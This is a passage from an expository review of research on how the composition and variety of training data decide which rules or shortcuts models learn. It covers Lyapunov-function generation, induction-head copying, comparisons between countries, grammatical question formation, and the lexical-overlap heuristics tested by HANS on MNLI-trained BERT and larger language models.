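The backward generator picks V and then builds a system that never increases it. The easiest way is to make the system move in the direction that lowers V fastest. Alfarano and colleagues rejected this because the model could then recover V by integration, which is a much easier problem. Instead, they multiplied each component of that motion by a random function that is never negative, and added random motion that does not change V because it is at right angles to the original direction. They also avoided a construction that would have left the steepness of V visible in the equations.

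Finally, they expanded and simplified the equations to hide how they had made them. In a simpler example of theirs, the roots 3, 5 and 7 are easy to read from the polynomial 2(x² + 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7) but not from its expanded form, 2x⁵ − 30x⁴ + 144x³ − 240x² + 142x − 210.

Even with these precautions, backward generation favours some systems over others. Alfarano and colleagues tested for this bias with forward data, which they made by generating random polynomial systems and keeping those that an existing solver could handle. This only worked for small systems, and it took thousands of hours of processor time to produce sets much smaller than the million backward systems generated in 210 hours.

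A model trained only on backward polynomial systems solved nearly all new backward systems and 73% of forward ones. Alfarano and colleagues argue that a model that had only learned to reverse the generator would have scored close to zero on forward systems. Forward-trained models solved at most 15% of the backward systems, but they had much less training data, which included no systems with four or five equations.

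The model's accuracy also depended on how many training systems shared a Lyapunov function. It solved 58% of forward systems when each function had one system, 73% when each had up to five, and 76% when each had up to 25. Accuracy fell to 68% with up to 100 systems per function, probably because the million training examples then contained too few different functions.

### Adding a few hundred forward examples

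Alfarano and colleagues then added a very small number of forward examples to the million backward ones. Some were ordinary Lyapunov functions, and others were barrier functions, which may be zero away from the resting point and are easier to find. The table gives the percentage of forward problems solved.

| Forward examples added | Lyapunov test | Barrier test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 35 |
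| 30 barrier | 75 | 61 |
| 300 barrier | 83 | 89 |
| 3,000 barrier | 85 | 93 |
| 30,000 barrier | 89 | 95 |
| 100 Lyapunov | 82 | 29 |
| 10,000 Lyapunov | 86 | 38 |

Adding 300 barrier examples, or 0.03% of the training data, raised accuracy on the barrier test from 35% to 89%. Small sets of counterexamples can have a similar effect on models trained on sentence pairs. The barrier examples came from a different generator, and nobody chose them for being problems the model got wrong, so adding them was not adversarial mixing.

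The jump on the barrier test probably overstates how much of the backward bias the examples corrected. The backward training data contained only true Lyapunov functions, so the barrier test changed both the task and the kind of system. Adding 10,000 forward Lyapunov examples exposed the model to many more forward systems but hardly improved its score on the barrier test. Much of the jump therefore seems to come from learning what kind of answer was acceptable. The rise from 73% to 83% on the Lyapunov test is a better measure of the correction, although a smaller model rose only from 70% to 72% with 0.1% barrier examples.

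The same addition helped the smaller model much more on new random polynomial systems with two or three equations, most of which are probably unstable. It raised the share of systems solved from 2.3% to 9.2%, while adding forward Lyapunov examples in the same proportion raised it only to 2.9%. The full-size model with 300 barrier examples solved 11.8% of a similar set, compared with 4.3% for the best existing method.

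These experiments don't show whether the extra examples gave the model a new way to find solutions or made it more likely to use one it already had. Alfarano and colleagues describe the model as a black box and did not examine its internals. For this task, users don't need to know how the model finds solutions, because a separate program checks whether each proposed function meets the conditions.

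## Copying and comparing: variety and quantity of examples

Unlike the search for Lyapunov functions, the copying task that Kawata and colleagues studied is simple enough that mathematics can be used to predict which method a small transformer will learn from a given mix of training data. The mix also matters when language models compare countries or learn English grammar, but the evidence in those cases comes almost entirely from the models' answers.

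### Two ways to copy

In the copying task, when the trigger appears a second time, the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. Each training sequence has ℓ random tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger, where ℓ is called the gap. The answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3, so a gap of 3 puts them at positions 5 and 9. A model can therefore learn "at position 9, copy position 5" without using the trigger.

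An attention head that follows the intended rule is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines it as a head that attends to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the score of the token it attends to. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this normally takes two layers. The first layer gives each position a record of the token before it, and the second attends to positions whose record matches the current token. Kawata and colleagues analysed a model with a single layer, so they put the record of the previous token directly into the input.

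The two gaps within a sequence are always equal, even when ℓ varies between sequences, so the training data never contains a conflict case. Any effect of varying ℓ is therefore due to variety alone.

### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues measure variety with a number they call the max-sum ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, then

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps)

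When every sequence has the same gap, R is 1. Suppose instead that the gaps are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, all equally common. The shares cancel out, which leaves

R = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13 + 1/14) ≈ 0.24

With twenty equally common gaps, from 10 to 29, R is about 0.09.

They proved that if R is below a certain threshold, the trained model copies by content and is right on every sequence up to the maximum length, whatever its two gaps are. If R is above a second, higher threshold, the model copies by position on at least some sequences with unequal gaps and gets them wrong. Both thresholds are of order 1/n, where n is the number of different triggers, so a model that must handle more triggers needs more varied gaps. The theorem doesn't give the exact thresholds, so a designer can't use it to determine whether an R of 0.09 is low enough for ten triggers, for example.

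### Why the content rule adds up

The proof follows a very short training run. All the weights start at zero, so the model at first spreads its attention evenly. One large training step then sets what the model outputs when it attends to a token, and a second sets where it attends.

In the second step, each training sequence strengthens a positional link from position 2ℓ + 3 to position ℓ + 2, and a content-based link from the trigger to any token that comes right after the same trigger. Each token gets a smaller share of the initial attention in a longer sequence, so a sequence strengthens both links by an amount roughly proportional to 1/ℓ.

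Sequences with different gaps ℓ strengthen different positional links, so the strongest positional link reaches only the largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ. With one trigger, these sequences all strengthen the same content link, which reaches the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps. R is the ratio of the first strength to the second. With n triggers, each content link gets only 1/n of the sum, while all triggers share the positional links. The model therefore follows the content rule once R falls below roughly 1/n.

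This fits the idea of learning as compression. Variety makes the positional rule longer to describe, because the model needs a separate link for every gap, but the rule remains just as accurate.

Longer gaps also lower R. With equally common gaps starting at 10, a designer needs 17 different gaps to bring R below 0.1. Starting at 1, it takes more than 12,000. But longer sequences cost more to process, since the cost of attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues calculated the cheapest mix, assuming a threshold of exactly 1/n. It uses gaps from 1 to n and makes each one common in proportion to its length. For ten triggers, the average squared gap is then 55, compared with 348 for equally common gaps from 10 to 26. (Their main theorem assumes gaps of at least 4, so it doesn't strictly cover this mix.)

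### Tests of the copying theory

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model on gaps from various ranges between 3 and 15, then tested it on sequences with unequal gaps. Accuracy tended to rise with the longest training gap, and the model needed a wider range when there were more triggers, as the theory predicts.

The weights also changed as predicted. After training only on a gap of 3, the model had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker content link. After training on gaps from 3 to 8, it had several weak positional links and a dominant content link. This is direct evidence that the mix of gaps changed the mechanism.

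The model's mistakes also matched the theory. Sometimes it copied the token at the halfway point. At other times, it copied from where the answer would be if the gap were the shortest one in training, regardless of where the second trigger was. This happened because short gaps create the strongest positional links. Both errors became rarer as the longest gap increased.

A three-layer transformer with ordinary training and no built-in record of the previous token showed the same trend, but the change from one method to the other was less sharp. This evidence comes from the model's answers and errors. Kawata and colleagues stopped training once the model was right on 90% of new sequences like those in training, so the experiment doesn't show what longer training would do.

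The theory may apply less well to larger models. The one-layer model must store each positional link separately, so variety weakens the links. A deeper network might calculate the halfway point from its current position. Every gap would then reinforce a single positional rule, and variety would no longer favor the content rule in this way. Kawata and colleagues leave other ways of representing position to future work.

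### Learning to compare countries

Unlike copying, deciding which of two countries is larger requires knowledge of the world. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how language models learn to make such comparisons. One obvious shortcut is to pick the country that the training text mentions more often. This often works because larger countries tend to get more mentions, but it fails in conflict cases such as Brazil and France. Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, mentions France about three times as often.

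Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of this text. Models of this size didn't learn the task from natural text alone, so the researchers mixed in synthetic sentences that name two countries and state which is larger. They varied the share of these sentences while keeping the total amount of text the same.

At regular points in training, they used a simple statistical model to predict the language model's choices from three features: how often each country had appeared so far, which country came first in the question, and the true areas. They then removed one feature at a time. The more the predictions worsened, the more that feature explained the model's choices at that point.

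All the models at first favoured the country mentioned more often. This tendency peaked at about step 200 of 7,560 and faded by step 1,000, whatever the share of synthetic sentences. After that, the models' behaviour depended heavily on that share.

| Share of synthetic sentences | Choosing by position in the question | Choosing by true area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Continues to the end of training | Never appears |
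| 0.01% | Continues to the end of training | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Short phase | Appears at about step 2,500 |
| 1% | No such phase | Appears within the first 1,000 steps |

The position phase is puzzling because a model can get worse as it moves from one heuristic to the next. The test includes every pair in both orders, so always choosing the first or the last country scores exactly 50%, which is worse than choosing the more frequent one. The smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion parameters, got 67% of comparisons right after 5 billion tokens of training but 44% after 693 billion.

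Chan and colleagues suggest that in each phase the model uses the most easily learned feature that helps it predict text at that point. This explains the frequency phase better than the position phase. Repeating a recently mentioned name may help the model predict ordinary text, and they suggest induction heads might cause this repetition, but they haven't tested that explanation.

### How much task data is enough

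The experiment only narrows the critical share to between 0.01% and 0.1%. At about 20 tokens per sentence, 0.01% is about 5,000 sentences, far fewer than the 23,220 possible pairs of countries. Below the threshold, the model may not have had enough information about the countries' sizes to replace its heuristics.

However, the examples' share of the training data may matter more than their number. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found similar thresholds for learning facts from biographies mixed with other text. When the biographies' share was too low, longer training barely helped, even after a model with 70 million parameters had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

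Chan and colleagues call the last phase the "correct algorithm", meaning that the model retrieves two areas and compares them. To check that the model wasn't only memorising pairs, they left 20% of the pairs out of the synthetic data in the 1% condition. True area came to explain the model's choices on these new pairs about as well as on the familiar ones. But the model could instead have learned to rank countries from the comparisons without learning any areas, which would also work on new pairs. They analysed only the models' outputs, so they can't tell which method the models used.

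### Making every country equally common

Natural text mentions some places far more often than others. In the OLMo-2 training text, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, and many places appear far less often. Chan and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance by selecting natural text that mentions all countries about equally often. They also made the countries equally common in the synthetic sentences, which made up 0.1% of the data in every version of this experiment.

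With the usual uneven text, the frequency phase was strong regardless of the synthetic sentences. It was much weaker with the evened-out text, and nearly disappeared when the synthetic sentences were even as well. In that condition, the model learned to choose by true area earliest and most strongly. Unlike feature balancing, evening out largely removed the frequency differences themselves, so the model had little to base the shortcut on.

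The synthetic sentences had more influence on the frequency phase when the task was to say which of two people was born more recently. Chan and colleagues think this is because natural text mentions people less often than countries, so the synthetic sentences make up more of what the model sees about people.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that selecting text by country also changes its topics. The selection also gives the model more text about rarely mentioned places, and the extra facts in that text could partly explain the faster learning. Even late in training, the models trained on uneven text kept some of their frequency bias and were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

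### The same phases in larger models

Chan and colleagues then examined saved versions of four OLMo-2 models, which had trained on natural text without any added comparisons. When comparing country areas, all four models first chose by frequency and then by position. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never got beyond choosing by position. The 13-billion-parameter model began choosing by true area after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

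They tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, such as the founding years of universities and the box-office earnings of films. Each had two versions, one asking for the larger value and one for the smaller. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency explained the model's choices best in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer. Early partial knowledge of the facts would not produce that pattern. Nobody varied the training data of these large models, so the results show that the phases occur at this scale but not what causes them.

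Chan and colleagues suggest that the two smaller models lack the capacity for the task, which would make this case similar to that of graphs too large for a transformer's layers. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked fully trained models to compare pairs of rivers, cities and other things, and separately asked them for the figures for each one. The models' comparisons would have been considerably more accurate if they had followed their own figures. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B gave more accurate figures than some much larger models but made worse comparisons.

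To find out which cues the models used, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions in which popularity, order and the model's own figures each pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, in every combination. They did the same for word association, meaning whether a name is linked to words like "longest". In every model, order had a larger effect than the other two surface cues, popularity and word association. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their own figures when those figures were accurate, while those with 7 or 8 billion did not.

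When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they all used their figures more consistently, and the gap between small and large models narrowed. The small models may therefore lack the ability to look up two figures and compare them in a single step.

### Which sentences teach a grammatical rule

Researchers who study grammar have long asked the same question about training mixtures. English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English).

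"My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is a conflict case. The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on 50,000 questions that included no conflict cases. In most of their experiments, they also trained the models to copy 50,000 statements word for word, and changed only these statements.

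The position of the extra clause made the difference. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, the clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the dogs that wait, the clause comes at the end. None of the 50 models, each with a different random seed, learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements to copy. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule. Every model scored 100% on new questions like those in training.

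Copying can affect how a model forms questions because the model also learns to predict each word of the original statement. In a right-branching sentence, the word just before the verb is often enough to predict the verb's form. But in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", the model has to connect "are" with "keys" rather than "cabinet". Qin and colleagues argue that a hierarchical representation tracks such connections more efficiently, and that the model then also uses it to form questions. They didn't examine the models' internals to check this.

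A second task, which involved changing verbs from the past to the present tense rather than copying, gave similar results. After "My zebra behind the peacocks", the correct form is "smiles", but a model that relies only on the nearest noun will choose "smile". When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on conflict cases with right-branching sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most learned the correct rule.

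### Why mixed sentences give mixed results

Small changes in the mix had large effects on the question task. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With 99% right-branching statements, models consistently learned the linear rule and scored 0% on conflict cases. Without the remaining 1% of centre-embedded statements, models followed neither rule and scored about 25%, roughly what random guessing would give.

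Qin and colleagues also saved each model every 2,000 steps and measured how much its score on conflict cases changed between saves. In some runs the score settled at either 0% or 100%, and in others it kept fluctuating, while accuracy on ordinary questions remained stable. With mixed statements, more runs kept fluctuating, and those that settled could end up at either extreme.

Their explanation is that the two kinds of statement favour different rules, and neither rule has a clear advantage on the questions. The random seed can then determine the outcome, as it did for the bracket checkers. In runs that keep swinging between the rules, the rule a model appears to follow also depends on when training stops. Li and colleagues found the same split in 79 models that had learned to form questions perfectly on ordinary data, with one cluster following the linear rule and the other the hierarchical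 rule.

As in the copying task, variety affected what the models learned, even without conflict cases or additional examples. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but varied the number of grammatical structures in them. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to familiar structures. With 5 to 20, the results were unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule.

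Variety also helps to explain the odd result at 1%. Right-branching statements have very similar structures, so the few centre-embedded ones provided most of the variety. When Qin and colleagues kept the 1% share but reduced the number of structures in it, models memorised familiar structures instead of learning a general linear rule. Variety therefore helped models learn a general rule, and the balance of sentence types determined which rule they learned.

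Adding a little data of another kind can also be worse than adding none. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained small transformers on two rules for continuing sequences and varied the number of examples of each. A few examples of one rule could stop a model from generalising the other, but enough of them could let it generalise the other rule from a set of examples that was too small on its own.

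## Sentence pairs written by crowd workers

Programs generated the training sentences in the grammar experiments, but developers have often paid people to write training sentences for natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradicts it, or leaves it open (usually labeled "neutral").

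### How the workers wrote the pairs

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), one of the most widely used sets of such pairs, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from existing texts, such as government reports, travel guides, phone conversations and fiction, and showed each one to a crowd worker, who had to write one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. 387 workers took part, and the training set has 392,702 pairs.

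This procedure balances the classes because every premise gets one hypothesis for each label, but it doesn't control which words the workers use. Workers can easily write a sentence that must be true by reusing the premise's words, perhaps dropping a phrase or changing the order. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suspect that workers often did this to save effort (*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*). But a neutral hypothesis has to add information, which usually requires new words.

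McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and doesn't in 261, so 89% are entailments, compared with a third of the whole set. The 261 exceptions, about one in 1,500 training pairs, are conflict cases for the shortcut "if all the words overlap, answer 'entailment'". A recount by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, gave 2,139 entailments and 241 exceptions.

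Many of the exceptions give only weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by keeping the overlap rule and adding a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction. Like the patched leap-year rule, the combined rule is still wrong but fails less often. That leaves 128 exceptions that the second shortcut doesn't cover, or about one in 3,070 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

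Complete overlap occurs in only 0.6% of the training pairs, so this shortcut, unlike counting brackets, can't produce a high score by itself. Models may instead learn a looser version, predicting entailment more often when the two sentences share more words. They can also pick up clues to the label from the hypothesis alone, a separate weakness of crowd-written pairs.

### A test built around conflict cases

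To find out whether models had learned such shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers three related heuristics for judging that a premise entails a hypothesis. The lexical overlap heuristic applies when all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise, the subsequence heuristic when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic when it is a complete phrase or clause from the premise.

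For each heuristic, they wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it doesn't. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in total. One template pairs "The N1 P the N2 V" with "The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces conflict cases for the subsequence heuristic, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" paired with "The actor ran".

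The nouns and verbs in HANS go together plausibly in any combination, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. Each verb also appears at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "not entailed".

| Heuristic | Pair on which it is right | Conflict case | BERT's accuracy on conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
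| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 16% |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" | 4% |
| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" | 16% |

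McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older kinds of network on MNLI. BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set, and the others scored between 67% and 77%. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics are right, every model scored at least 93%. On the pairs where the heuristics are wrong, the three older models scored between 1% and 11%.

BERT's few correct answers were unevenly spread across sentence types. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Given the premise "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time, but it always accepted "The lawyer danced".

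People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the difficulty of the sentences can't explain why the models' errors were so one-sided.

### Adding pairs from the same templates

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set. Half of these were conflict cases, so this was a form of adversarial mixing. It also came close to feature balancing, since the share of entailments among pairs with complete overlap fell from 89% to 53%. After training on the expanded set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed. One of the older networks still got only 26% of the lexical overlap conflict cases right, because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish a sentence from a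 rearranged copy.

BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the 30 templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues trained new models with six templates left out of the added pairs, tested them on those six, and repeated this until they had left out every template once. On the 15 conflict templates, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% with MNLI alone to 56%, but on the 15 entailed templates it fell from 98% to 73%. Overall accuracy on the left-out templates was 64%, compared with 55% without any added pairs. This 9-point gain is much smaller than the 45-point gain when the added pairs included all 30 templates.

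Some of what BERT learned did carry over. It got every subject-object swap right even when the added data contained none. On a separate set of sentences comparing people and animals, its accuracy on conflict cases rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones.

In other cases, BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut. When trained without the two templates for clauses that follow words like "unless" and "because", it labeled nearly all such clauses as not entailed. So it was right every time about sentences like "Unless the senators ran", which doesn't entail that the senators ran, but only 3% of the time about ones like "Because the banker ran", which does entail that the banker ran. Passives also had two templates, one entailed and one not. BERT scored 0% on whichever one McCoy and colleagues left out, apparently because it had learned to give every passive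 premise the label of the other template.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min and colleagues consider two possible explanations for BERT's original failure. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, the large amount of ordinary text BERT learns from before it is trained on MNLI doesn't give it the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT has this knowledge but doesn't use it, because MNLI contains too few examples that show how grammar affects the answer. Earlier tests had already provided some evidence for the second hypothesis by showing that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

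The hypotheses make different predictions. If BERT already encodes the relevant grammar, a few examples of one construction should be enough to make it use grammar, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If it doesn't, it will need many examples of each construction.

Min and colleagues made new pairs by swapping the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the neutral hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some labels were questionable, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained 15 models with each set. The largest set was 0.3% the size of MNLI's training set. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the lexical overlap part of HANS, with 100 models trained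 on MNLI alone for comparison.

| HANS pairs | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conflict cases | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Subject-object swaps | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clauses | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All entailed pairs | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Entailed passives | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |

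Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. Most of the gain on the conflict cases came with the first 405 pairs, and tripling that number added only two percentage points. Even if all 405 pairs had complete overlap, 76% of the training pairs with complete overlap would still be entailments. Complete overlap therefore still predicted entailment fairly well, but BERT relied on it much less.

The kind of pair mattered more than the number. Min and colleagues also tried keeping the original MNLI premise and changing only the hypothesis. Even 1,215 of these pairs raised accuracy on the conflict cases to only 44%, probably because many of the pairs were not conflict cases. The original premise in the example, "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", doesn't include the word "contain". Pairs of scrambled sentences with random labels had no reliable effect.

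### What the swaps taught BERT

The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses support the Missed Connection Hypothesis, because the added pairs were all simple swaps. But BERT also became less likely to answer "entailment" in general, which lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs.

Adding the accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs separates these two effects. If a model can't tell the two kinds apart, its accuracies on them add up to about 100%, whichever answer it prefers. On the lexical overlap pairs, the sum rose from 124% to 150% with 1,215 added pairs, so BERT did get better at telling the two kinds apart. On the subsequence pairs, accuracy on conflict cases rose from 5% to 23%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 99% to 85%, so the sum rose only from 104% to 108%. On passives, the sum fell from 101% to 80%.

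Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had the knowledge for several constructions but may lack it for passives, so each hypothesis could be partly right. But their results also fit a cruder rule that needs little grammar. In a swapped pair, a noun that comes after the verb in the premise comes before it in the hypothesis. The same happens in their examples of conflict cases with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and "and". It doesn't happen with a passive premise such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers".

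A model that rejected any hypothesis in which a noun had moved ahead of the verb would therefore do well on the first four kinds of conflict case and fail on passives. It would also reject entailed passives, and it would miss the subsequence cases, where the words stay in order. BERT can't have learned only this rule, because its accuracy also fell on some entailed pairs in which no noun moves. But the experiments don't rule out that the rule accounts for a large part of the effect.

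### One hundred runs of the same training

HANS scores also vary widely by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier that produces the final answer. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the lexical overlap conflict cases ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps, it ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

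The 0% on swaps in the original HANS test was therefore an unusually low result from a single run. The best copy trained on MNLI alone (55%) also beat the average for models trained with 101 swapped pairs (46%), so comparing one model before a repair with one after it could be misleading. Accuracy on non-entailed passives varied less, and no copy got more than 4% of them right.

The researchers suggest that training can reach many solutions that do equally well on MNLI, and that small random differences determine which one a model learns. The random seed had a similar effect on the bracket checkers and the models that formed questions, whose training data also fit more than one rule.

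Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these solutions in the weights of the same 100 models. They took two models with weights θ_A and θ_B and blended them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

They moved α from 0 to 1 and measured each blend's loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. When both models were among the five best on the lexical overlap conflict cases, or both were among the five worst, the loss rose little or not at all along the way. When one was among the best and the other among the worst, there was a clear barrier of higher loss between them. The two kinds of model therefore occupy separate low-loss regions of weight space, which the researchers call basins.

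Grouping all the models by the size of these barriers produced two clusters. A model's position relative to the clusters was a much better predictor of its HANS accuracy than the sharpness of its minimum (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly). Models in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster took sentence structure into account, but they were also more prone to the constituent heuristic, a shortcut that requires more grammar.

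Longer training may not move a model out of its basin. Juneja and colleagues tracked this on a different task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the cluster that generalised better, while those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly there. A shortcut of this kind would remain after the extra training that ends a loss plateau.

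The barriers are evidence that models with the same MNLI score differ internally, since finding them requires only the weights and ordinary MNLI pairs. They don't show what either kind of model computes. Juneja and colleagues also didn't examine models trained with swapped pairs, so it's unclear whether those pairs move BERT from one basin to the other.

### Larger and newer language models

BERT did no better when *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the experiment. BERT models trained on MNLI averaged 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the lexical overlap conflict cases. Training that discounted automatically detected shortcuts raised the average on the conflict cases to 54.3%, but results varied widely between runs.

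Larger models can fail in the same way when the training data is biased enough. Zhang and Pavlick trained Llama-2-7B on pairs they had selected so that every entailed hypothesis, and no other, overlapped completely with its premise. The model's accuracy on the lexical overlap conflict cases fell towards zero. This is direct evidence that the link between overlap and entailment in the training data can cause the failure.

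Training on very few examples doesn't avoid the problem either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained models from the OPT and OLMo-2 families on 32 examples from SNLI, an older crowd-written set. The models scored between 50% and 57% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Several had hardly learned SNLI itself, but the best one scored 83% on SNLI and only 57% on HANS.

Models that answer from a prompt, without extra training on NLI pairs, can do considerably better. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with up to 405 billion parameters. The models did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt and much better with a few, and the larger ones generally did best. The models probably hadn't memorised the test questions, because the researchers found almost no HANS sentences in the training data they checked.

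Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS without any examples, compared with 84% and 52% for BERT models they trained on MNLI. They don't report GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflict cases separately, so it is unclear whether its remaining errors follow the old heuristics.

They also added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score on HANS to 87% but lowered its score on MNLI to 75%, because the representations exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model more likely to answer "not entailed". A model's HANS score can therefore rise because its preferred answer changed, as partly happened with BERT.

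GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers of large language models rarely report NLI results, so there is little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Those models probably do better than GPT-4o, since GPT-5 made no mistakes on the SimpleLogic-style problems.

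## Sentence pairs written by language models or by adversaries

The shortcuts in MNLI came from the habits of the people who wrote it, so sentences produced in a different way might avoid them. Researchers have tried generating sentences with language models, which can produce many at low cost, and paying people to write sentences that a model misclassifies.

A simple test measures how much a writer's hypotheses reveal about their labels. The researcher trains a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on both sentences, so with three equally common labels this classifier should be right about a third of the time. If it does better, the hypotheses contain clues to the label. The classifier is itself a shortcut, so its error rate is d, the share of conflict cases in the data.

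Several groups ran this test on crowd-written data in 2018 and found that hypothesis-only classifiers did far better than guessing. For one of the datasets, SNLI, workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, describes the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, they often denied that anyone was there, and all 1,784 SNLI hypotheses containing "nobody is" are contradictions. To write an entailment, they used more general words, so that a dog in a field became an animal outside. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added something the caption left open, such as a person's purpose. A small network given only the hypotheses got 61.6% right, compared with 89.4%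 when given both sentences.

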